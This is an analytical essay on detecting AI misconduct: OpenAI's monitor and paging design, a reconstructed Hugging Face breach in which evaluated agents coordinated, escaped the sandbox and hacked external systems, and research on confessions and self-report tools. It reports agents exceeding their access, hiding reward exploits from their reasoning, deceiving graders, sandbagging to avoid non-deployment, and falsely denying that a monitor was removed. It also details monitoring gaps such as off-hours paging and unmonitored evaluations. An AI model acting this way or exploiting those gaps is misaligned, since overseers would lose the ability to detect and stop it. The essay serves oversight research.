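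More recently, OpenAI has used agents as auditors that repeatedly change a task to try to get another model to misbehave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes models that used other people's credentials to complete a task, or fabricated replacement records without telling the user. Because the auditors set up the situation, OpenAI can check whether its monitors would have noticed the misbehaviour. However, an invented situation may look artificial, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

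### Which alerts page a person

After an alert passes through the layers, its handling depends on its severity. Only P0, OpenAI's highest level, pages the security team immediately, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). A real problem that is graded too low may wait in a queue even if the alert describes it correctly. To the overseer this would be a miss, but a count of missed detections would not include it.

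Where OpenAI has paging switched on, high-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert, NDTV Profit reports. Only alerts about the training of the most capable models can page staff at any hour, according to Diario TI. For most other traffic, OpenAI pages people only during working hours, and it has turned paging off for internal Codex traffic. It limits paging because false alarms are too frequent to page people around the clock about everything.

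That choice is understandable given how nurses and students respond to unreliable alarms, but it leaves long gaps in coverage. A 40-hour working week covers only 24% of the week, while agents work around the clock. An alert from an evaluation at 18:00 on a Friday might wait 63 hours, until 09:00 on Monday. In March OpenAI had said that serious cases in its coding traffic reached a person within 30 minutes. Without paging, someone would have to keep watching a queue to achieve that.

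Even in the best-protected work, a model could misbehave for about 76 minutes while every part of the chain performs as intended. Suppose a model in training starts to misbehave just after a review, and OpenAI has achieved its aim of a review every 30 minutes. The next review flags the problem half an hour later, the page takes 15 minutes, and the responder uses the full 30 minutes to decide. Control Room may then allow output for another 35 seconds.

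Some critical alerts can automatically pause the affected work during the investigation, which in this example would save up to 45 minutes. Because a pause does not wake anyone, it may also be the best way to cover the gaps at night. OpenAI has not said how many kinds of alert can trigger a pause.

### Why an alert does not change a model's reward

OpenAI also has to decide how to use alerts in training. If a model loses reward whenever the monitor catches it misbehaving, it can avoid the penalty by behaving well or by keeping the misbehavior out of its written reasoning, which the monitor relies on heavily. OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit flaws in the reward while hiding this in their reasoning.

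For this reason, an alert leaves the reward unchanged, and the flagged example stays in the training. A run that earned its reward by cheating may therefore still teach the model to cheat. OpenAI accepts this risk to preserve the monitor's ability to detect what the model is doing. The monitoring is also asynchronous, so training continues without waiting for investigations to finish. This saves time, but the model may have taken many more steps before anyone hears about a problem.

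Avoiding that incentive may not be enough to keep the reasoning readable. According to Diario TI, OpenAI says that advanced models such as Astra have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals. *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's warning that if future models become even harder to monitor in this way, it would soon have "significantly reduced confidence" that its current monitors can detect many forms of misconduct.

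Probes and network logs don't depend on an agent's written reasoning, so they become more valuable as that reasoning becomes less reliable. The weakness of the October design is that it doesn't use probes on internal Codex traffic or the most advanced training runs. In those settings, the network-log comparison is run only if a reviewer that reads the agent's reasoning has first found something wrong.

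A decline in readable reasoning would also make alert counts hard to interpret. Suppose a monitor raises 100 true alerts about one model and 60 about its successor. If it caught 80% of the first model's bad runs and 48% of the second's, each model had 125 bad runs, and the number of alerts fell only because the monitor missed more of them. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that its measurements depend on the failures its monitors can detect, and that monitors may miss misbehaviour.

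### What a customer receives

OpenAI runs a version of this monitoring on some of its customers' agents, covering tool use by models that it places at the critical level for cybersecurity risk. Unlike the internal system, this version does not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's staff, so the customer acts as the overseer.

Companies that build agents usually use OpenAI's models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The protection they get depends on which API they use and how they use it. The table is based on OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Misalignment monitoring*, as it stood in early September 2026.

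| How the customer's agent sends requests | Monitored | OpenAI can send an alert | OpenAI can stop the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with a feature that links requests together | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, without such a feature | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chat Completions API | No | No | No |

To stop a conversation, OpenAI has to recognise the next request as part of it. It can do this if it stores the model's reasoning between requests, if the customer uses a connection that stays open, or if OpenAI's own software condenses the earlier conversation. Otherwise it can send an alert about a request but can't block later requests in the same conversation. Other safety checks still apply to the Chat Completions API.

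Suppose the agent that began copying customer records at 02:10 belongs to one of these customers. As in training, the monitor reviews the agent's actions while the agent works, and it flags the copying at 02:14. OpenAI warns that an action may already be complete when the monitor identifies a problem, so the agent may have finished copying by then. Stopping the agent would not undo the copying.

If OpenAI can block the conversation, the agent's next request fails with an error code. The customer's software has to recognise the code and stop sending further actions. OpenAI tells customers not to retry automatically. There is no general way to resume the conversation, so a false alarm can end a long task for good.

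OpenAI sends the alert separately through a webhook, an automatic message from one server to another, to an address that the customer has registered for that project. The message, of type `safety.alert.created`, includes the time and an identifier for the alert, but nothing about what the agent did. The customer's server checks the message's signature, confirms receipt, and then uses the identifier to fetch the alert from OpenAI with a key that has permission to read it.

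This keeps sensitive details out of the first message, but it adds a step that can fail. A customer could receive the webhook but be unable to retrieve the alert because its key has expired or belongs to another project. OpenAI's server then responds that it cannot find the alert, and it may respond the same way if the record is missing or incomplete.

A successful request returns identifiers for the agent's request and the model's response, a category of error, and a field for the reason. This field can be empty, for example when the customer has a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI does not keep the content of their requests. Even when filled in, the field only describes the category and includes no transcript or investigation report. The engineer who gets up at 02:20 has to match the identifiers to the company's own records to find out what the agent copied. If OpenAI keeps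 no content for privacy reasons and the customer has kept no records either, there may be nothing left to check.

Another field, `request_paused`, is true when OpenAI has registered a block. The agent may not have stopped, because a command that was already running on the customer's computer may continue, as it could under Control Room. The engineer has to check the computer itself to find out whether the agent has stopped.

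OpenAI states that the alerts customers receive or retrieve do not provide a full audit history, and that its monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate work. A company that received five alerts in a year therefore can't conclude that it had five incidents.

Among customers with monitoring, the least protected are those that use the Responses API without linked requests and have never registered an address for alerts. OpenAI may detect the copying, but it can't stop the conversation and has nowhere to send the webhook. A customer whose receiving server has crashed is in much the same position until the server is back up, and its engineers won't know about the crash unless they have put a heartbeat on that server.

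## The Hugging Face incident, in which the alert came late

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had not connected the test to the monitors that read its coding agents' work. The alert that led OpenAI to the breach came eight days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and 68 days after an agent left the first unauthorised message for other agents. But staff had received earlier signals, including a security alert two weeks before the breach.

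### Ten weeks of signals

Most of what outsiders know about these signals comes from OpenAI, which published a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, came out the same day. It covers what the agents did from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 July as the start date. METR's report does not cover the events of May, the alert of 19 July or OpenAI's own investigation, so it does not confirm the history in this table.

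| Date in 2026 | Signal | What OpenAI did | Distance from the first code run on Hugging Face, 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Staff saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn of it | About six weeks before |
| 27 June | A security alert about a search of the internal network | Let the test continue | 14 days before |
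| 5 July | An alert after an internal service crashed | Rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July | 6 days before |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | Asked whether the breach affected its own data | 5 days after |
| 19 July | A security alert about unusual account activity | Began stopping the test the same day | 8 days after |

The message board began on 12 May, when an agent in training needed a file it could not reach. It left a note asking for the file on Artifactory, the internal service from which agents installed software. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet from runs that should have had no access to it. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access at about that time.

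Responders traced the alert of 27 June to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They saw that the test's agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory and using it to reach other machines, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and replaced it with a rebuilt version, which wiped the agents' message board.

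On 6 July, the rebuilt service refused three attempts to reach outside addresses. Another attempt succeeded 35 hours later, and the agents had a new message board by the end of that day. According to METR, about 1,200 of them had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July, or roughly nine a minute. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

*AI’s warning shot has arrived*, published by Transformer, reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and told law enforcement without knowing whose models were behind it. After the public announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents only on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored outside the company, asking Hugging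 Face to replace them, and learning that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with the intrusion.

The first security alert came 46 days after the first message, and another 22 days passed before anyone stopped the test for good. About a third of the 68-day delay came after a working alert had reached a person who could act on it.

The alert fired at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, which was 05:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials against the tool.

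### The monitors were not running

Before the incident, OpenAI's monitors for this sort of conduct covered many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding work, but OpenAI states that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The 99.9% coverage that the company announced in March referred to coding traffic, so the figure could be accurate and still leave out some of the riskiest work. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, thezvi quotes a journalist's report that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default. It is less clear whether the monitors covered the training runs of May and June, in which the agents first learned to leave each other notes.

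OpenAI had a reason to remove some protections, since it wanted ExploitGym to measure the most a model could do, and a filter that blocked hacking would have spoiled the measurement. But that reason did not apply to a monitor that only read the transcripts and paged someone, because it would not have changed any agent's score.

According to OpenAI, the filters that protect its public products would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym answers as unsafe. But the test asks for working attacks, so the filters would probably have flagged agents that stayed inside the sandbox too, and their alerts would have given a responder little idea that anything had gone wrong. OpenAI's result for "auto-review" is more useful evidence. This feature has a second model check actions that need special permission before the agent takes them, and in preliminary experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous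 actions in each run that OpenAI tested.

### Staff who knew about the message board

Within two days, the people who handled the July outage had found the compromise, closed the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker. But the leaders responsible did not know about the message board or grasp why it mattered, even though the team in late May and the responders of 27 June had both seen it in use.

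Rebuilding Artifactory could fix only a flaw in Artifactory, not a habit that the models had acquired. OpenAI notes that the agents behind the second message board had trained while the first one existed. If the people responding had known that agents in separate runs had been helping each other for weeks, they would have had good reason to expect another attempt and to keep the test closed for longer than two days. FirstEnergy's computer staff and operators had likewise each known only part of the problem in 2003.

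The decision of 27 June is harder to assess because OpenAI has not explained it. One plausible reason is that agents in a hacking test are expected to hack. When a security tool detects someone searching the network and the responder traces the search to such an agent, the alert seems to have an innocent explanation, and the responder can end the inquiry. But the responders had also found that agents which should have been working alone were communicating, which the test did not explain.

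OpenAI's 30-minute rule, adopted after the incident, might not have changed the outcome, because it deals with alerts that may be false. On 27 June the alert was true, and the responders knew its cause but judged that it did not require a stop. A responder today could still file real but expected activity as a false positive. A better rule for this case would require escalation whenever an agent crosses a boundary, whatever its purpose. OpenAI says it is developing such triggers, including for attempts to get around a boundary and for unauthorised coordination between separate runs.

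### The alert that did fire

Ordinary security software raised the alert on 19 July when it flagged unusual requests involving the accounts that Artifactory used. It did not need to read the agents' chain of thought to do so.

Such software monitors only a narrow range of activity, however. The agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own systems, and an alert about that attack led the company to discover the earlier one on Hugging Face. OpenAI says that the activity on its own systems played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, when the attack on Hugging Face ended, the alert would presumably never have fired. Hugging Face might still have traced them, because its own investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service, but OpenAI would then have depended entirely on Hugging Face to tell it what its models had done.

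### "Could have" and "should have"

OpenAI's technical report says that some of the missed signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its post from the same day says "should have". ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes the milder version but treats it as an admission that OpenAI should have noticed sooner. The stronger wording seems right to me only as a judgement on the process, since the 27 June alert gave staff enough information to stop the test.

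The critic thezvi had gone further in July, calling the episode a total lack of oversight and arguing that the model had not worked hard to hide from OpenAI, which "just didn't look". The August documents support the point about hiding. The agents did try to deceive the automated grader, but they wrote openly about it in their chain of thought, where a monitor could have found plenty of evidence. OpenAI found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

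Staff looked in late May and again on 27 June, when they understood a good deal of what they saw, so the claim that nobody looked now seems too simple. This is arguably worse for OpenAI than the original criticism. A company can install monitors if it has none, but more alerts will not help much if responders keep deciding that the activity can continue.

OpenAI and its critics largely agree that reasonable monitoring would have caught the agents. OpenAI claimed in August that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, and in October it published a test to support this.

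### The October replay

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July with its new monitors running. Business Today reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped the sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would be a large improvement on the actual delay of eight days after the breach.

OpenAI's dates leave it unclear when the 30 minutes in the replay began. The agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July, 88 hours before they first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. An alert 30 minutes after they regained access would have come more than three days before the breach, and OpenAI would probably have said so. The published figures fit better with a later escape, which the technical report places on the night of 9 July. If OpenAI counted from that escape, the agents had already been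 reaching the internet for about two days when the 30 minutes began.

The monitors may also have had an unfair advantage. When OpenAI reviewed its past training runs after the incident, it used "the hindsight of our investigation", in the words of the August post, to improve its monitor's recall (the share of real cases that a monitor catches) for the types of behaviour seen in July. The accounts of the replay mention only the current monitors, so it is unclear whether these included the improvement. If they did, the replay mainly shows that OpenAI's monitors can recognise the incident used to tune them. Even if they did not, the people who wrote the monitors' instructions and set their thresholds knew what had happened in July.

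A cleaner test would use the monitors as they were at the start of July, before anyone could have tuned them to the incident. Diario TI notes that OpenAI ran the reconstruction itself and that no independent validation has appeared.

A useful replay would also report false alarms. A monitor that flagged every ExploitGym run would have alerted the security team within 30 minutes too, but the team would have learned to ignore it. OpenAI could run the same monitors over tests in which agents hacked only permitted targets, and publish how often the monitors paged someone.

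The size of the incident also made detection easier. More than 50 agents joined the new message board within hours of its first message. If its misses were independent, a monitor that caught only one misbehaving agent in 20 would have had a 92% chance of flagging at least one of those 50, but only a 5% chance of flagging a single quiet agent. An alert before the breach was therefore fairly easy to achieve, and the 30-minute delay is the more impressive part of the result.

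Because a replay ends when the page goes out, it cannot show whether the person paged would have stopped the test, which is the step that failed on 27 June. It also does not show that the page would have gone out promptly on a weekend. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, and the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on a Saturday. ExploitGym was an evaluation, so under OpenAI's October limits its alerts could not have paged anyone outside working hours. If the agents had escaped on Saturday 11 July instead of Thursday 9 July, the page might have waited until Monday, when the attack was nearly over.

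### A live detection in September

The September breach, in which a model in training reached the internet, is better evidence because no one knew in advance that it would happen. OpenAI's monitors detected it within 15 minutes. In July, the agents' renewed internet access lasted eleven and a half days before an alert exposed it.

Most of that gain came from having the monitors running this time. The human response improved less. A person opened the alert within three minutes, but because of confusion over whether to stop the run, most of the time between the escape and the shutdown passed after detection. Diario TI reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment.

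One success is weak evidence of how often the monitors succeed. A monitor that caught only half of such escapes would still have had an even chance of catching this one. If another model reached the internet that month without triggering an alert, OpenAI may not know about it and so may not have been able to report it. The September case also occurred during a training run, where OpenAI's paging is fastest, so it may not show how well alerts work during evaluations like the one that went wrong in July.

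### Other developers that learned late

OpenAI was not the only company that took weeks to learn what its models had done. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. In another case, an AI model accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. Its developer learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. By then the developer had known for between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August it found out. A faster alert would have shortened only the time before it found out.

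Anthropic found its cases by looking for them after OpenAI's disclosure, according to thezvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*. A miscommunication had given its test environment open internet access 141,006 times, and in three instances a model broke into a real company's systems. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the faulty tests dated back to April, so the longest delay may have been around three months. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might have taken much longer to check.

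Continuous monitoring would have been practical here. Three breaches in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, rare enough for most alerts to be false. But a monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the runs would have raised only about 141 false alarms. One person spending five minutes on each alert could have reviewed these and the three real ones in about 12 hours.

One of Anthropic's models stopped by itself when it realised that its target was real. In thezvi's view, a model in that position should do more than stop, and Claude should have alerted Anthropic.

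## AI models that report their own misconduct

If the Anthropic model that stopped by itself had sent a message, there would have been almost no delay in detection. Since late 2025, several research groups have trained models to send such messages about their own conduct.

An agent's report on its own misconduct can draw on the processing that led to the action, including anything the agent never wrote down, whereas an outside monitor has to infer the reasons from the agent's actions alone. Self-reporting also takes far fewer resources than outside monitoring, since a short report adds only a few lines of output.

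A model willing to deceive a user may also be willing to deceive in its report. In October 2026, for example, an agent falsely denied that it had removed a monitor. Designers of watchdog timers avoid letting software judge its own health for a similar reason. A high overall reporting rate can also conceal the problem. Suppose a model misbehaves carelessly in 100 runs and deliberately in ten. If it reports 95 of the careless cases and none of the deliberate ones, it has reported 86% of its misconduct, but the overseer does not know about the cases that matter most.

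### A confession with its own reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to give a model a reason to report honestly. After answering, the model receives a system message (an instruction that doesn't come from the user) to produce a second output, which OpenAI calls a confession. In it, the model lists the stated and implied instructions and limits that the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

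During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a task keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets a further reward for admitting it. With a single combined score, a model that confessed could lose its reward for the task, so training would teach it not to confess.

The judge that scores the confession usually doesn't know whether the model cheated. If it did, OpenAI could penalise the cheating directly. The model might therefore learn to fool this judge too. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) responds that the truth is usually easier to support than a lie. It gives a hypothetical example of a hard programming task where an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick earns more reward on average.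 Admitting the trick afterwards is easy because the model can point to the line of code that does it. If the judge accepts that admission 90% of the time and a false denial only 50% of the time, the honest confession earns more reward on average.

The argument for training models to confess depends on a false denial being less likely to convince the judge than an honest admission. In a reply to the confession work, *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a reader objects that a false "this is fine" can be as hard to check as the original answer. If the judge accepted such denials 95% of the time, the same training would reward lying. The reader expects confessions to help with blatant cheating by present systems, but not much with systems far more capable than people.

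OpenAI tested the argument by using a weak judge for both rewards. The task was to write sentences with set numbers of words, which the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put a number such as "(12)" after a sentence whatever its real length, and this fooled the judge more often as training went on. The confessions, which the same judge scored, became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure. Barak and colleagues explain that even a poor judge can confirm a mistake once the model has pointed it out. Word counts are a favourable case because anyone can check them, and a subtle flaw in a long program would be a harder test.

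Just asking for a separate report may achieve much less. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) studied a report requested by prompt alongside the answer, without special training. The record mirrored the prose, so an overseer with both would have learned little more than from the answer alone. Instructions can still help in some cases. The same paper cites Guo and colleagues (2026), who found that specifically telling a model to report problems reduced deceptive reporting when its tools failed.

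### What confessions leave out

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess misconduct and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, rule-breaking, invented facts and scheming. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all answers. Because that total includes answers where the model behaved well, the share of misconduct it failed to admit is higher. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of the tests, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

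Nearly all the missed reports occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise that it had made a mistake. This eases the concern that models deliberately hide misconduct, but leaked records harm a customer just as much when the agent was confused.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to state that it had failed a particular objective and less likely to say it was unsure whether the misconduct had happened. The training may have made confessions more thorough without making the model more willing to tell the truth. A test that gave the model a reason to lie in the confession itself could help distinguish these two effects.

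On one test, the results seemed to get worse. The model had been told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. In most of the apparent misses, it admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it was trying to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline. An overseer needs that reason because wrong answers alone look like a quality problem, while deliberately failing a safety test would justify paging someone.

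The fixed form of a confession also limits what it reveals, because a model that leaves a rule off its list of objectives can assess every listed item honestly and never mention that it broke the missing rule. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might answer the questions people ask without disclosing what they didn't know to ask about. They think a chain of thought is better at revealing such things. In their first comparison, a monitor often did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, although confessions helped in some tests. Many of the tests looked for the influence of a hint or a bias, which a confession is not designed to report.

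Confessions still worked when the model answered without any chain of thought, so they could remain useful if written reasoning becomes harder to monitor, as OpenAI fears.

However, a confession comes too late to stop the misconduct it reports. If the invented agent began copying customer records at 02:10 and finished its work at 06:00, even an honest confession would come almost four hours after the copying began.

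### Agents that call a reporting tool

An agent could instead report its misconduct while it is happening. *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) trained agents to call a tool, `report_scheming()`, whenever they secretly pursued a goal that their overseers would not want. The training aimed only to teach agents this one small action, which the researchers thought would be easier than changing their goals or making them honest in general.

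The researchers built 45 artificial work environments in which the agent had to complete a user's task while following instructions to pursue a hidden one. A labeller given both tasks identified each tool call that served the hidden one, and the researchers inserted a call to the reporting tool beside it. After filtering, they had about 400 pairs of contrasting runs for each model, which they used to train GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

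The tests used 15 different environments, where agents could plant hidden weaknesses in code, misuse access to a computer system or work against a user in an office. Some gave the agent up to 70 tools, and typical runs had about twice as many steps as those in training. Lee and colleagues measured how often an attack both succeeded and went undetected:

undetected successful attacks = share of attacks that succeed × share of those that nobody detects

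| Model | Undetected successful attacks before training | After training | Successful attacks reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% | about 89% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% | about 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% | about 78% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that training did not change how often attacks succeeded. On that assumption, GPT-4.1 mini still failed to report about four in ten of its successful attacks, so the method does not work equally well for every model.

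Self-reports also did better overall than an outside monitor based on GPT-4.1, even when the monitor could read the agent's private reasoning. The advantage was largest when each step looked innocent. An agent that always books one airline's expensive flights may be favouring a vendor, but no single booking proves it. When one action was plainly suspicious, such as downloading malware, the monitor did as well or better. The monitor missed 38% to 46% of the attacks that the agents reported, so using both methods should catch more than either alone. Neither method fully withstood prompts that an adversary had tuned against it, but combining them worked best.

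Lee and colleagues set the monitor to wrongly flag 5% of harmless runs, a rate they consider generous. In the earlier example of 10 million runs, that would mean about 500,000 false alarms. They saw almost no false self-reports in harmless runs, but even finding none in, say, 1,000 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%, or 30,000 false alarms in 10 million runs. A company would have to count self-reports over a very large amount of ordinary work to know whether they would be precise enough for daily use.

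Training agents to ignore hidden instructions also reduced attacks, but GPT-4.1's compliance with harmless system instructions that looked like side tasks then fell from 97% to 4%. Training agents to report their own misconduct has a practical advantage because it leaves their ordinary work mostly unchanged.

### Does the habit carry over to new misconduct?

An overseer needs AI models to report even the kinds of misconduct that nobody thought to include in training. Lee and colleagues tested whether a trained model would do this, using an agent that managed a company's email and discovered that an executive wanted to replace it. The agent could blackmail him, leak confidential information or cancel an emergency rescue. In training, the model had been told to misbehave, but here it had no such instructions. The reporting habit still carried over, and it grew stronger as the number of training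 pairs rose from 42 to 395.

That is the most encouraging result so far, but blackmail is easy to recognise as misconduct. An agent that is only trying to finish its task, as OpenAI's coding agents often were, may treat a security limit as another obstacle. It may never classify its behaviour as scheming and therefore never call the tool.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) tested whether models trained to admit mistakes in simple factual answers would also admit to hidden objectives. The researchers gave the trained models a hidden objective and questioned them after they had carried it out, first with a choice between two answers and then with three open questions. Some models also had a decoy objective, a false one they could admit to instead of the real one. The trained models did admit to hidden objectives, though nothing in their training had concerned such objectives.

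This success depends on training that supplies wrong answers, which the model learns to give half the time before admitting they are wrong. That makes the method unsuitable for a product. In a 2026 follow-up on GPT-4.1, *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, Chaurasia, Tan and Li selected factual questions that the model had originally answered correctly. After the original training, the model got 43% of them wrong, compared with 9% when they asked the untrained model again. Their own version of the training raised the error rate to 48%.

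The researchers then trained the model on its own mistakes instead of supplied errors. The error rate fell to 11%, but most of the honesty no longer carried over. In one test, they told the model to defend an answer and conceal any mistake, then asked whether the answer had been truthful. After training with supplied errors, the model confessed 48 percentage points more often when its answer was wrong than when it was right. After training with its own errors, the difference was five points, about the same as without training. The researchers tested two explanations and found little support for either. They used one model and mostly one random seed, so the result needs repeating, but for now the method seems better suited to auditing a copy of a model than to training the one that customers use.

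High scores after honesty training should also be compared with scores after ordinary training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tried several honesty datasets on two Qwen models, with a set of ordinary chat examples as a control. The ordinary examples also produced high honesty scores, so without them the researchers might have credited the whole improvement to the honesty data.

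### Mistakes the model has not noticed

A model can't report an error that it doesn't recognise. Chaurasia and colleagues asked two models they had trained whether various wrong answers were correct. Both models rejected 89% of the wrong answers that they would never have given themselves, but when the wrong answers were their own, one rejected 47% and the other only 27%. In the confession tests, too, most misses came from confusion. A different model may therefore catch errors that the first one doesn't recognise.

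Some models also admit to things they may not have done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about traits such as inventing citations and promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed to each of four such traits in 17.5% to 20% of its answers to the relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. Each rate is rough because it comes from 40 questions. Some of the confessions may be true, since language models do invent citations without special training. But a company that changed the model behind its agents could see self-reports increase eightfold even if the agents' conduct stayed the same.

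### Whether the habit lasts

Developers keep training their models, which could erode a reporting habit and leave them with a false sense of security. Lee and colleagues argue that the habit should be hard to suppress for the same reason that jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its limits) are hard to eliminate: both rely on a model's strong tendency to continue a pattern. This is an intuition about why the method works, and their tests measured the habit soon after training, not after months of further development.

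*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) concludes that models' disclosure of their own failures is unstable under reinforcement learning, which is a reason to doubt the reliability of self-reports. The paper studies a controlled form of reporting and does not claim to show how common the problem is in deployed models.

As a remedy, Barak and colleagues propose adding confession training to every environment in which OpenAI trains a model, which they could do because their judge does not need to know the truth about each answer. The model would then practise confessing throughout that training. This seems better than training the habit once and hoping that it survives, but their published experiments were small. Nobody appears to have published a test of either confessions or the reporting tool on the most capable models of late 2026.

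If a company trains a model against the misconduct it confesses, the model might learn to confess less. OpenAI leaves rewards unchanged after an outside monitor's alert because of the same risk.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) recommends treating even trained self-reports as advice and checking them against independent evidence before acting, since an unreliable report can be worse than none. For a warning system, that means investigating a confession promptly but treating the absence of one as almost no evidence of good behavior. It would be a serious mistake to reduce outside monitoring because the agents have confessed nothing.

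### Agents that wake up to check a list

Some agent products use the word "heartbeat" for another kind of report, which would be more clearly called a "scheduled check". The agent wakes on a timer, works through a checklist and decides whether to tell the user anything. It normally sends nothing if all is well, so a missing message is not the warning it would be with a true heartbeat.

Lens Agents, a product whose agents can watch a company's servers, has such a check. According to Lens' *Heartbeat Monitoring*, it runs every eight hours by default, and users can shorten the interval to as little as one minute. Suppose a company chooses two hours, and a payment program starts crashing shortly before the 02:00 check. The agent reads its checklist, queries the servers and writes a report, which must pass three filters before it reaches the company's web chat or Slack.

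| Step | Purpose | A real warning it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | Limits the cost of checking | A fault that comes and goes between checks |
| Checklist | Tells the agent what to examine | Copied customer records, if the list covers only crashes |
| Filter for empty reports | Prevents blank messages | A fault that the agent overlooked |
| Filter for duplicates | Drops a report identical to the last one delivered, for 24 hours | A second crash described in the same words |
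| Judgement by another model | Drops reports that repeat the last alert in new words | A known fault that has become worse |

An engineer receives the 02:00 report and restarts the program. The 04:00 check finds no problem, so the agent sends no report. At 05:30 the program crashes again, and at 06:00 the agent happens to describe the crash in the same words as before. The duplicate filter drops this report because it matches the last one delivered, only four hours earlier. The engineer will probably take the silence as proof that the restart worked.

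If the wording differs, a small, fast AI model decides whether the report adds anything to the last alert. It might reasonably drop a second message about high memory use, even though use has risen from 81% to 97% and the server is about to fail. The model can also drop a repeat of an alert that nobody read. An identical report passes the duplicate filter after 24 hours, but the model may still drop it because it adds nothing new.

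If the judging model doesn't respond, Lens sends the report anyway, so the worst result is an unnecessary message. After five failed checks in a row, the schedule stops and Lens notifies the user. But if the organisation has exceeded its spending limit, the agent skips the check, and the skip doesn't count as a failure. An agent stuck in a loop could therefore use up the budget and stop the checks that might have revealed the loop.

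OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents that communicate through chat apps, had a different weak point. In the version that OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* described in May 2026, the agent ran every 30 minutes by default, read a checklist and replied with a fixed all-clear code if nothing needed attention. If a reply began or ended with the code, the software removed the code and dropped the rest of the message if it was 300 characters or shorter, which is about 50 words and enough for most warnings. An agent that wrote the code and then added "although last night's backup failed" would have sent its user nothing.

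By default, that version did not send the results of checks to any outside chat, even when they contained a warning. OpenClaw's *Configuration*, from October, shows that the default had changed to a direct message to the owner, while the 300-character rule remained. Another code means that no reply is necessary. According to OpenClaw's *Automation troubleshooting*, for some scheduled jobs this code at the end of a text suppresses the whole text, whatever its length. The software records why it suppressed the text, which helps someone who already suspects that a message is missing.

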